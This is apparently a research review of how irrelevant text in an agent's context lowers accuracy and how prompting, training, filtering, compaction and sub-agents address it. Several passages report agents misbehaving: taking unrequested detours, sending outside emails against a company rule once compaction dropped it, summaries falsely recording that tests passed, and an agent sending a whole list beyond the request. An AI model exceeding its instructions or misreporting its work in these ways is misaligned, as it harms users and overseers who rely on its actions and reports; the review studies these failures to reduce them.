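Sessions with an unrequested detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and made the developer wait 105% longer. The engineers adjusted for differences such as the developer, the type of task and the number of files read. But they did not assign comments to sessions at random, and an agent may have more reason to look up old bugs when a session is already difficult. They also did not measure whether the final code was worse.

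Agents usually skim past the same comments that humans do, according to the article's figures, although the article describes these comments as a call to action for agents. If each affected session contained one such comment, agents made unrequested detours in about 0.6% of the sessions (0.13 × 0.06 × 0.83). The article also lists outdated specifications and documentation as causes, but the engineers measured only the comments.

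### Lost rules and ignored rules

An agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context, or because the agent doesn't follow a rule that is still there. The two failures look the same to an observer. In the opinion piece *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026) confuses them. Anand imagines an agent whose rules have been "pushed right out of active memory", then blames weakened attention, which can only affect rules that are still in the context.

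Suppose a rule stays in the context with probability $k$. The agent obeys it with probability $f$ if it is there, and happens to act in line with it with probability $b$ if it isn't. The agent then complies with probability

$$C = k f + (1-k)\,b$$

If $k$ is 80%, $f$ is 95% and $b$ is 50%, the agent complies 86% of the time. Keeping the rule in the context every time would raise this to 95%, and closing the remaining five-point gap would require the model to follow the rule whenever it is in the context. A larger context window may raise $k$, but it doesn't raise $f$ and could lower it if the extra space fills with irrelevant text.

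Rules can disappear when the context window fills up, when a summary leaves them out, or when software converts the conversation into another format. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examined conversion software, which developers use to switch between models from different companies. The paper's main example is an instruction given in the middle of a conversation. If the conversion drops it, the model never receives the instruction and isn't at fault for not following it. The paper checked 685 conversions and grouped the suspected losses into 54 cases with 18 different mechanisms.

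Models also neglect instructions still in the context. Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages of a conversation and too little to those in between. In Huang and colleagues' study, the most common error (39 of the 104 cases) was continuing in the manner of an earlier reply when the user had just asked for something else. When Kate and colleagues lengthened conversations from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, models became 13% to 40% worse at putting a detail from an earlier message into a tool request.

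None of these three experiments tested safety rules, and the one that varied length used models from 2025 or earlier. Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents followed their instruction file closely even when it was wrong, but most of their runs were short. A direct test would give agents the same rule, have them face the same final decision after histories of different lengths, and confirm each time that the rule was still in the context.

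### How small losses add up

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so a small loss of accuracy at each step can matter. If one failure ruins the task, the chances of success at each step multiply, as with the longer word problems in GSM-DC. Over 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of its tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36%. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool use in conversations, similarly scores a series of tool calls by multiplying the accuracy of each call given that all the earlier ones were correct.

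The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the other tasks are free of errors. If half the tasks have a success rate of 100% per step and the other half 98%, the average is still 99%, but the agent finishes 68% of all tasks instead of 61%.

Recovering from errors makes a bigger difference. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises to $p + (1-p)c$.

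| Success per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 98% | 36% | 61% | 90% |

The extra point of error at each step leads to a 24-point loss when the agent repairs nothing, but only about a 5-point loss when it repairs nine errors in ten. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents that followed an outdated instruction recovered in 130 of 133 runs, usually within a few tool calls. A missing folder is easy to notice, though. If the agent in the invoice task swapped days and months, the program would still run, and the error would remain unless a test covered it.

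An agent's errors also stay in its context, where they can make later errors more likely. This may partly explain why NoisyBench's tool-using workflow did badly with distractors.

An agent can also recover by starting the task over. An agent that finishes 36% of its tasks would finish about 74% of them within three independent attempts, if something reliably detects each failure. Attempts in the same context are not independent, because the model reads its earlier failures before it tries again.

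## Ways to keep irrelevant text out, and what each achieves

Starting a task over removes all the irrelevant text from an agent's context, but also everything useful the agent has found. Less drastic methods either leave the irrelevant text in the context and try to make the model ignore it, or remove it before the model answers.

### Ignoring compared with removing

The clearest comparison of the two approaches uses images instead of text. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about a single image (for example, asking where a wine glass is), and added as many as five other images. For four of the five benchmarks, they rejected any added image that might support an answer by itself. The fifth already included distractor images. They asked each question several times with the answer options in different positions and averaged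 the results.

Researchers tested three open models under several conditions. In one, they named the right image in the prompt and told the model to ignore the others. In another, the model first chose which image seemed relevant, and the researchers deleted the rest before asking the question again. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with five added images.

| Benchmark | Right image alone | All six images | All six, right one named | Only the image the model chose |
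|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (sizes of objects) | 87.7% | 67.7% | 79.3% | 87.1% |
| What'sUp (positions) | 97.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| CV-Bench (space and depth) | 78.3% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 74.7% |
| MIMIC (counting) | 74.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 64.8% | 58.8% | 54.5% | 61.2% |
| Average | 80.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 76.7% |

Naming the right image recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost, or 18%. Deleting the other images recovered 9.3 points, or 71%, even though the model sometimes kept the wrong one. When it kept the right one, accuracy necessarily recovered fully, because the model then received the same input as in the test without distractors.

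The 18% figure is probably too low. On three benchmarks, the model was less accurate when the prompt named the right image than when it had no help, which is hard to explain as distraction. The prompt that named the image also asked for "exactly one letter (A, B, C, D)", while the removal test used the original instruction, so the new wording may have caused some of the errors. On CLEVR and What'sUp, where naming the image did help, it recovered about half of the loss or slightly more. Removal still did better on both, so the main finding probably holds, but by a smaller margin than the averages suggest.

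Removal can also lower accuracy when the model keeps the wrong content. With five added images, LLaVA-OneVision chose the right image only 26% to 34% of the time, partly because it tended to pick the second image regardless of the question. Deleting the images it didn't choose therefore usually deleted the evidence, and the model was less accurate than when it saw every image. InternVL3 chose the right image more often, but its mistakes still cancelled out most of the benefit of removal.

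The study also separated content from length by replacing the added images with solid black ones of the same size. Five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average across the three models, compared with 13.3 for real images, so content accounted for about 76% of the loss. That share varied a lot; for Qwen2.5-VL, it was 91% on CLEVR but 24% on the counting questions. The black-image results may still overstate the effect of length, because a black image is an unusual input, like a long run of blank space in text.

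### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it can ignore irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to their prompts for school word problems. In prompts with one example solved step by step, this instruction raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. The share of base problems that the model solved no matter which irrelevant sentence was added rose from 6% to 15%. When the model first split the problem into smaller questions, the instruction raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.6%. An instruction that only told the model to solve school problems made no significant difference.

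Combining this instruction with a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised the best single-attempt accuracy to 82.8% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary problems. Using four worked examples without distractors instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But with the instruction in place, using four examples instead of one lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on problems that had distractors and needed more than two steps.

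The instruction adds only a few tokens. A majority vote over 20 solutions raised the step-by-step method's accuracy much more, to 88.1%, but the model had to write all 20.

Prompting helped less on harder tasks. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt format designed for finding information in large collections of documents. With hard negatives in the context, this format raised the mean of the eleven NoisyBench scores by about one point for Qwen3-4B and half a point for Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained six points with hard negatives but lost three with random chat history.

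Instructing a model to ignore irrelevant text may help when the model can recognize a useless sentence but uses it anyway, as seems to happen in school problems. It can't help much when the model mistakes a hard negative for evidence, because the instruction doesn't identify which text is irrelevant.

### Training models to pick out the evidence

Training can address that mistake directly. Lee and colleagues built a training set in which questions came with helpful hints, distractors, both or neither. They compared three ways of using it:

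- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward lets the model make its own attempts and rewards correct answers.
- The third method adds a "rationale-aware reward". During its reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it considers helpful into a marked passage, and a second model rewards it if that passage matches the reference text.

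The outcome reward is the same whether a model used the evidence or ignored it and remembered the answer. The extra reward is meant to favour using the evidence. The table gives simple averages of the eleven scores with hard negatives, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Untrained | Imitating answers | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
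| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Training the models to imitate answers made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases a model's existing abilities. Reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models a lot, but most of the gain came from the outcome reward. The rationale reward added about two to three points for each model and reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors.

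The published gains look larger because they are relative changes in harmonic means. For the 8B model with hard negatives, the harmonic mean rose from 6.3 to 25.6, which the paper reports as an improvement of more than 300%. The 55.4% gain reported for Qwen3-4B with random documents appears to be a calculation error. The paper gives the harmonic mean of that row's eleven scores as 55.5, but it is 44.6, so the gain is 25%.

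Huynh and colleagues trained their model to give the same answer with and without distractors. They added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{answer loss} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's set of probabilities for the answer options when it sees only the right image, and $p_N$ is the set when it also sees $N$ distractor images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p_N$ is from $p_0$ and is zero when they are identical. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on this term.

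| Training of Qwen2.5-VL | No distractors | Five distractors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Answer loss only | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
| Answer loss and consistency term ($\lambda = 1$) | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |

These figures count a question as correct only if the model gets it right with every order of the answer options. Ordinary training on examples with distractors closed more than half of the gap. Adding the consistency term raised accuracy by almost three points both with and without distractors, so it did not narrow the gap further. Across tests with one to five distractors, ordinary training lowered accuracy on the counting questions from 64.1% to 56.4%. The consistency term prevented this drop, with accuracy at 65.8%.

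A trained model needs no filter or other extra step when it answers a question. In this respect, training is more practical than masking attention heads, which requires someone to identify the irrelevant text first. But training requires access to the model's weights, and it has to include distractors like those in the text the model will be given. Both studies used small or medium-sized open models, which had more room for improvement than the best models have now.

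### Having the model extract the evidence first

A model can also filter its own input. In 2023, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar at Meta proposed System 2 Attention, in which a model rewrites its input without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version alone.

Du and colleagues used a similar method that copies text instead of rewriting it. The model recites the evidence from the long context, and the researchers put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%.

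Not all of that gain came from removing the essays. The method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, perhaps because reciting the problem made the model process it twice. Accuracy with the method still fell by 9.5 points as the essays grew to full length, presumably because the model sometimes recited the evidence incorrectly.

GPT-4o gained less on questions about collections of documents. On the harder of two sets, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% with 128,000. On the easier set, accuracy did not change at 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues did not report figures for the open models on these questions, because those models recited the wrong text so often that they did worse than when answering directly.

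This method doesn't save money on a single question, because the model has to read the full context once before shortening it. It helps most when the evidence is easy to find but hard to use in a long context.

Lee and colleagues tested three more elaborate methods of managing context on NoisyBench. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on earlier failures, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of useful notes, and ACE organizes the context as a playbook of strategies. None noticeably improved robustness. Lee and colleagues explain that the methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task required. All three rely on a language model to select what matters, and distractors can cause errors in that selection too.

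This is a problem for any filter that uses the same model as the task. But the result is weaker evidence about filters in general, because these three methods were designed mainly to improve the instructions and notes that a model carries from one problem to the next, rather than to delete misleading passages from a single prompt. A model may also do better when it only has to judge whether a passage is relevant than when it has to judge relevance and solve the problem at once.

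### Selecting passages with a search program

A simple search program can't be misled by an argument, because it doesn't interpret arguments. Ghaffari and colleagues tested one as a filter on 100 questions that each need facts from two paragraphs, which they hid in contexts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered either from the whole context or from the 16 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question. They kept the selected passages in their original order so that only the amount of text changed.

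The share of questions for which all the needed evidence survives is called filter recall. Here, both paragraphs had to be among the 16.

| Tokens in the context | Typical number of passages | Filter recall | Accuracy with the whole context | Accuracy with 16 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 29 | 94% | 66% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 232 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 930 | 86% | 59% | 64% |
| 256,000 | 1,857 | 82% | 59% | 58% |
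| 512,000 | 3,711 | 79% | 57% | 59% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the irrelevant passages did no measurable harm, so the filter had no lost accuracy to recover. At 512,000 tokens, the filter hurt almost as much as it helped. It raised GPT-4.1's correct answers from 47 to 56 on the 79 questions for which it kept both paragraphs, but lowered them from 10 to 3 on the other 21, for a net gain of two.

Keeping more passages restored much of the lost evidence. At the longest context length, keeping 192 passages raised recall from 79% to 93% and accuracy from 59% to 64%, seven points higher than with the whole context. That seven-point difference could still be chance, since there were only 100 questions and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 14 points. At 128,000 tokens, where recall was already fairly high, keeping 64 passages instead of 16 lowered accuracy slightly, from 64% to 62%.

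The saving in text is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Even with 192 passages, the filter cut GPT-4.1's prompt from 504,000 tokens to about 25,000, a reduction of about 95%, with no sign of lower accuracy at that length. The word matching itself needs no language model.

### Deleting or summarizing old tool output

An agent's context grows with every step, so the agent needs to filter it repeatedly. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two common filters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In the paper's preliminary tests, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step.

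The simpler filter keeps the agent's reasoning and requests but replaces every tool result older than the last ten steps with a short placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The other filter uses a language model to summarize the oldest 21 steps once 31 have accumulated, and keeps the last ten word for word. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

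| Model | Everything kept | Old results deleted | Old steps summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

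Deleting old tool output cut costs by about half in four of the five cases, but on average it left the share of solved problems unchanged, at 33.3%. None of the individual improvements was statistically significant. If the old output had been distracting these agents badly, deleting it should have helped more. Either the agents mostly ignored it, or the harm from losing useful results cancelled out the benefit of removing distractions.

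Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both filters save money without significantly reducing the number of solved problems. In their own table, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer problems under either filter, and its solve rate fell nine points with summaries. Deletion still cut its cost per solved problem from $1.39 to $0.66.

Summaries also made some agents take more steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 44 with deletion and 50 with neither. The researchers suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries increased the cost by up to 7%.

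The right amount to keep depends on the software around the model. When the researchers used the deletion filter in another agent program, OpenHands, keeping only the last ten steps lowered performance drastically, and they had to keep 58. OpenHands leaves failed requests in the history, so the last ten steps may contain little useful information. The researchers also tried deleting old results first and summarizing only after many more steps. This cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone, in a test on only 50 problems.

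Costs also depend on where the filter makes its changes. Many providers store the processed start of a prompt and charge as little as a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, but the model must reprocess everything after a change. Suppose an agent gets that lowest price and deletes a 30,000-token result near the start of a 100,000-token context. The next request costs as much as 70,000 new tokens, instead of the 10,000 it would have cost without the deletion. Each later request saves the equivalent of 3,000, so the deletion pays for itself only after 20 more requests. Deleting results from about ten steps back avoids most of the extra cost, because the text before them can still be reused.

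### What summaries lose

Summarizing an agent's history, now usually called compaction, has become common in agent software but is still unreliable in 2026. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts from runs in which an agent completed a long task, compacts the context partway through and checks whether an agent can still finish. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 68.5% of cases, and the average was 56.7%. Compaction did not cause all of these failures, because an agent that succeeds once won't always succeed again from the same point, even with its full history.

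Summaries can mix guesses with facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most include instructions to list decisions and next steps. The model that writes the summary may therefore invent a plan, and the agent that reads it can't tell that plan from something it had established earlier. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history before deleting that history, and removing any entry the history doesn't support. In the invoice task, this check would catch a claim that the tests had passed when the command had found no tests to run, but it would miss the omission of a fact, such as the date format in the settings file.

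The timing of compaction matters too. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), agents usually compact when the context window is nearly full or at fixed intervals. Waiting until the window is nearly full leaves irrelevant text in place for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and delete information the agent is still using. A model can also be given a compaction tool and left to decide when to use it, but in earlier work that *CTXAgent* (2026) describes, open models did not recognize on their own when their context had deteriorated. Stronger models may be better at this.

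A safer design makes the removal reversible. In *ACM* (2026), an agent can replace old messages with a summary at any point, while the software saves the originals in a file. If the agent later needs a detail, it asks a question, and a second model reads the saved messages and returns only the relevant information. This requires an extra request, and the agent still has to realize that something is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect an error in a summary from the summary alone.

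### Separate contexts for subtasks

An agent can also avoid collecting irrelevant text by handing part of the work to a sub-agent with its own context. The sub-agent reads whatever it needs and returns a short result. *Slipstream* (2026) contrasts this approach with single agents that keep their whole history.

In the invoice task, the first four steps added 12,500 tokens to the context, mostly search matches and the contents of an unused tax module. A sub-agent could carry out those steps and return only the name of the right module. The main agent would then reread about 12,500 fewer tokens at each of the six remaining steps, saving about 75,000 tokens in total. But the sub-agent needs its own instructions and tool descriptions, which take up 14,000 tokens if it gets the same ones as the main agent.

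Recursive Language Models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed in 2025, apply the same idea to a single long input. The text stays outside the model's context as data in a program. The model writes code to search the text and send selected parts to fresh copies of a model, and it sees only the results.

Separate contexts keep irrelevant text out of later steps, but the sub-agent still reads both tax modules and could choose the wrong one. The main agent would then get the wrong name with no sign that there was an alternative, whereas an agent that had read both files might notice its mistake later. A sub-agent asked only for the module's name may also not mention the date format, so the main agent would have to ask for it specifically or open the settings file itself.

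## When an agent gains by taking in less

It may seem strange that an agent could do better by reading less. Someone who gets a useless page can simply skip it, so one more page should never hurt. The argument that it can hurt a language model has four premises:

1. For an ideal reasoner, free information never makes a decision worse on average, and irrelevant information makes no difference.
2. A language model is not an ideal reasoner, because irrelevant text changes its answers.
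3. A model can't fully ignore text that is in its context.
4. There is a filter that removes enough irrelevant text without losing too much evidence.

Irrelevant text would not make an ideal reasoner less accurate, so an agent can gain from removing it only by saving the resources needed to read it or by avoiding the model's errors in handling it.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

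The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts and can first make an observation at no cost. Let $g(k,j)$ be the probability of result $k$ multiplied by the expected value of act $j$ given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result:

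$$\max_j \sum_k g(k,j) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$$

The right side can't be smaller, because for every result the best act is at least as good as the single act chosen on the left. The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing the best tax system for each state, which can't produce a lower total than imposing one system on the whole country.

Suppose the agent in the invoice task has to choose between tax modules A and B, and A has a 60% chance of being the right one. A comment in the code names the right module 80% of the time, whether that is A or B.

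| | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Comment names A | 48% | 8% |
| Comment names B | 12% | 32% |

Without the comment, the agent should choose A and will be right 60% of the time. If it reads and follows the comment, it will be right 48% + 32% = 80% of the time.

If the comment named the right module only 55% of the time, the agent should choose A whichever module it named, and it would still be right 60% of the time. An irrelevant line, such as one that sets a date format, also leaves the agent's accuracy at 60%. An observation therefore brings no gain whenever every possible result leads to the same choice. Ahmed and Salow conclude that a rational agent may make a free but irrelevant observation, although it has no reason to. A filter that removes only irrelevant text does not improve an ideal reasoner's accuracy.

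In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, before Good's paper. Skyrms also explains that the proof assumes the observation does not change the situation. Costello breaks this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes would do better not to look.

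Philosophers have found cases in which even a good reasoner should refuse free information. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of a plot summary that spoils a crime novel by revealing the villain. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions that an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" looks good but loses. At every position, the observation favors the losing bet, so someone who plans to bet should not look. It is controversial whether evidence can work this way. Neither example supports the argument for filtering irrelevant text, because in both the observation bears on the decision.

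### Where a language model differs

Irrelevant text doesn't change an ideal reader's probabilities. A model that changes its answer because of such text is not updating correctly, so Good's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem can fail for people in the same way. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced such failures to flaws like forgetfulness and wishful thinking.

But without the theorem, we know only that extra text could do harm. If module A is the right choice 60% of the time and module B the other 40%, an agent that always chooses A will be 60% accurate. Irrelevant text that makes it choose B one time in ten lowers its accuracy to 58%. The effect is reversed for an agent that mistakenly always chooses B, since text that makes it choose A one time in ten raises its accuracy from 40% to 42%. Zhang and colleagues found changes in both directions on individual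 questions, so only measurement can show whether a given kind of text lowers a model's accuracy overall.

The argument depends on the premise that a model can't ignore what it has read. An agent that has looked at something can usually still do what it would have done without looking. So if even a poor reasoner could recognize irrelevant text and set it aside, it would lose nothing by reading it, and the guarantee would hold again.

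The premise is strictly true of any model that uses softmax attention over its whole context, because every token gets some weight, but a tiny weight may not change any answers. The case for filtering depends on how much accuracy the model loses when the irrelevant text stays in, which varies with the model and the text. In the image experiment, telling a model which picture to use recovered only part of the loss, but the best current models lose little or nothing when the added text is obviously irrelevant.

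### How good the filter has to be

Let $F$ be the model's accuracy with everything included, $C$ its accuracy when the filter keeps all the needed evidence, and $B$ its accuracy when the filter loses some of it. If $r$ is the filter recall, accuracy with the filter is

$$rC + (1-r)B$$

Ignoring costs, the filter pays if this is greater than $F$, which means that

$$r > \frac{F-B}{C-B}$$

as long as $C$ is greater than $B$. The table uses invented values, with $C$ at 92% and $B$ at 30%. The third column applies when a question needs five pieces of evidence and the filter keeps or loses each one independently. Each piece must then survive with a probability equal to the fifth root of the required recall.

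| Accuracy with everything included | Required recall | Required survival of each of five pieces | Change with 95% recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 86% | +28.9 |
| 80% | 81% | 96% | +8.9 |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | −1.1 |
| 92% | 100% | 100% | −3.1 |

A filter with 95% recall greatly helps the weakest model in the table but harms the two strongest. As models get better at coping with irrelevant text, filtering it out recovers less accuracy, but losing a piece of evidence still lowers accuracy by the same amount. A model that copes well with irrelevant text therefore needs a better filter to benefit.

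A filter's mistakes lower accuracy less when the model can often answer without the evidence, for example from memory. If $B$ were 60% instead of 30%, the required recall for the model at 90% would fall from 97% to 94%. The third column is also a little too strict in many cases, because it assumes the filter keeps or drops each piece independently, when filters often keep or drop neighboring paragraphs of a document together.

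In one test, Ghaffari and colleagues cut GPT-4.1's context down to 16 passages. The threshold for real questions, which is the required recall, is calculated here from their counts of right answers.

| Tokens in the context | Actual recall | Required recall | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 97% | −2 |
| 8,000 | 94% | 99% | −3 |
| 16,000 | 94% | Over 100% | −5 |
| 32,000 | 92% | 92% | 0 |
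| 128,000 | 86% | 76% | +5 |
| 256,000 | 82% | 84% | −1 |
| 512,000 | 79% | 75% | +2 |

The last column had to agree with the comparison of the two recall figures, because both come from the same answers, so the comparison accounts for the results but does not test the condition. It shows that the required recall was much lower in very long contexts, where GPT-4.1 had more accuracy to regain. At 16,000 tokens, even perfect recall would not have been enough, because the model did slightly worse with the filtered text on the questions where the filter had kept all the evidence. All of these thresholds are rough, because there were only 100 questions at each length and the filter lost evidence on only 6 to 21 of them.

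A filter can also save money. If the saving per question is worth $s$ correct answers, the required recall falls to $(F-B-s)/(C-B)$. With $s$ at 0.02, the model at 90% needs a recall of 94% instead of 97%. A filter that rarely removes evidence can therefore be worth having even when irrelevant text doesn't affect accuracy.

### Why the gate inequality cannot prove a gain

Ghaffari and colleagues also have a mathematical result about filters, which they call gates. It extends their theorem about competition for attention. If a filter leaves at most $K$ distractors and misses the evidence with a probability of at most $\eta$, accuracy obeys

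$$A \le \eta + a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^K$$

The inequality sets an upper limit on accuracy. In the earlier example with an evidence score of 3, the limit was 25.9% with 1,000 distractors and 98.7% with 10. But accuracy could still be 10% when the limit is 98.7%, so a higher limit doesn't show that the filter helped.

Missed evidence also raises the ceiling, because the proof allows for the model answering correctly whenever the evidence is missing. If the filter leaves 10 distractors but misses the evidence 30% of the time, the ceiling becomes 128.7%, which is too high to limit accuracy. Deleting the entire context would raise it further.

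Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a filter improves the bound when the miss rate is smaller than the reduction in interference from distractors. This is sensible advice, and the recall condition expresses the same trade-off. But it doesn't follow from their inequality, in which both quantities raise the upper bound on accuracy. Proving a gain would require a lower bound on accuracy with the filter that is higher than the upper bound without it. Their original theorem could provide that upper bound if its assumptions held, but the lower bound has to come from measurement.

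### Judging relevance before the question is known

An obvious objection to filtering is that nobody can tell what is irrelevant until the later questions arrive. Suppose an agent's history contains 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and a later step will need one of them. A filter that runs after the question is known can keep just that fact, but one that runs earlier has to keep all 1,000 to be sure of including it. If the earlier filter keeps half and the agent guesses when the fact is missing, the agent will be right 75% of the time.

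Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat this as a problem for every method that shrinks a model's memory. They estimate that a method applied before the question is known must keep extra bits equal to the question's entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify which question it is. In the example, that would be about 10 bits, but the early filter needs 999 more bits than the late one to be equally accurate, so their estimate can be far too low.

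An agent can often avoid this problem by waiting to filter. *Contexture* (2026) examined complete agent histories and found that 64% of the tokens were candidates for removal because later tool operations had produced newer results. The invoice agent's old copy of the tax module is an example. These tokens are only candidates, since an agent may still need an old version for comparison. Waiting also means that the model reads the text for several steps before the filter removes it. But the filter can then use what the agent has done instead of predicting what the agent will need.

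Other rules use dependencies between steps. The design in *Beyond Compaction* ranks an old episode that a recent decision relied on above a recent episode that nothing relied on. This would protect the settings file in the invoice task while the agent was still using the module name from it. But the design might not protect the date format in the same file if no step had used that format yet.

### When a later step needs what is gone

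Even a filter that is usually accurate will sometimes remove text the agent needs later. If the removal is permanent, the agent has to do without the text or find it again. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents whose summaries compress even the latest findings so heavily that the agents have to rediscover them, which takes extra tokens and time.

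Permanent losses also accumulate. If each round of filtering independently has a 97% chance of keeping a fact, the fact has only a 74% chance of surviving ten rounds. If the software saves the original, a later round can't destroy it. Colaco and Lahjouji expect errors from repeated permanent summaries to grow faster than the number of rounds, but to stay level if the system can fetch back what it removed.

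The recall condition covers reversible removal with a small change. If the agent recovers a share $q$ of the evidence that the filter removed, the effective recall is

$$r + (1-r)q$$

A filter that keeps the evidence 90% of the time falls short of the 97% that the model with 90% accuracy needs. The agent would reach 97% if it recovered just over two thirds of the missing evidence.

The agent can recover what it removed only if it realizes that something is missing. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the agent chooses which tool results to archive and writes a note about each one. The software then replaces each result in the context with the note and a reference to the archived original. If the agent notes only that the settings file names the tax module, it has no reason to reopen the file when it needs the date format. An archived result can also be out of date.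 After the agent corrects its edit in step 9, the test results from step 8 show only how the old version of the code performed.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The software keeps a complete log of tool results and shows only part of it in the context window. It removes a result from the window only if the result can be retrieved. It also removes a record of a failure only if the failure is in the log, because an agent that can't see a failed attempt may assume that nobody has tried that approach.

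But saving everything doesn't guarantee better results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of compacting an agent's history on long programming and research tasks. In one, the software saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location. This did no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent's own files already held most of what it needed for these tasks, so the saved history added little. It might help more in a long conversation, where the user's instructions often aren't recorded anywhere else.

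Summaries can also add errors, such as invented plans. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a user asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the next step as sending the whole list, and the agent then sent every title it had found. $C$ may therefore be lower for a summary than for a filter that only deletes text, even when the summary keeps all the evidence.

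### Warnings and rules

A filter may also remove a warning. This objection is more serious, because a warning can seem irrelevant for hundreds of steps and then matter a great deal.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in constructed scenarios. In one, a company rule forbids emails to outside addresses. The agent does some harmless work, the software compacts its history into a summary, and a user then asks it to email an outside lawyer. Across nine such tasks, the agents never broke the rule while it was in the context, but they broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. In a closer check of 81 cases, they broke it in none of the 18 where the summary kept the rule and in 40% of the 63 where the summary left it out.

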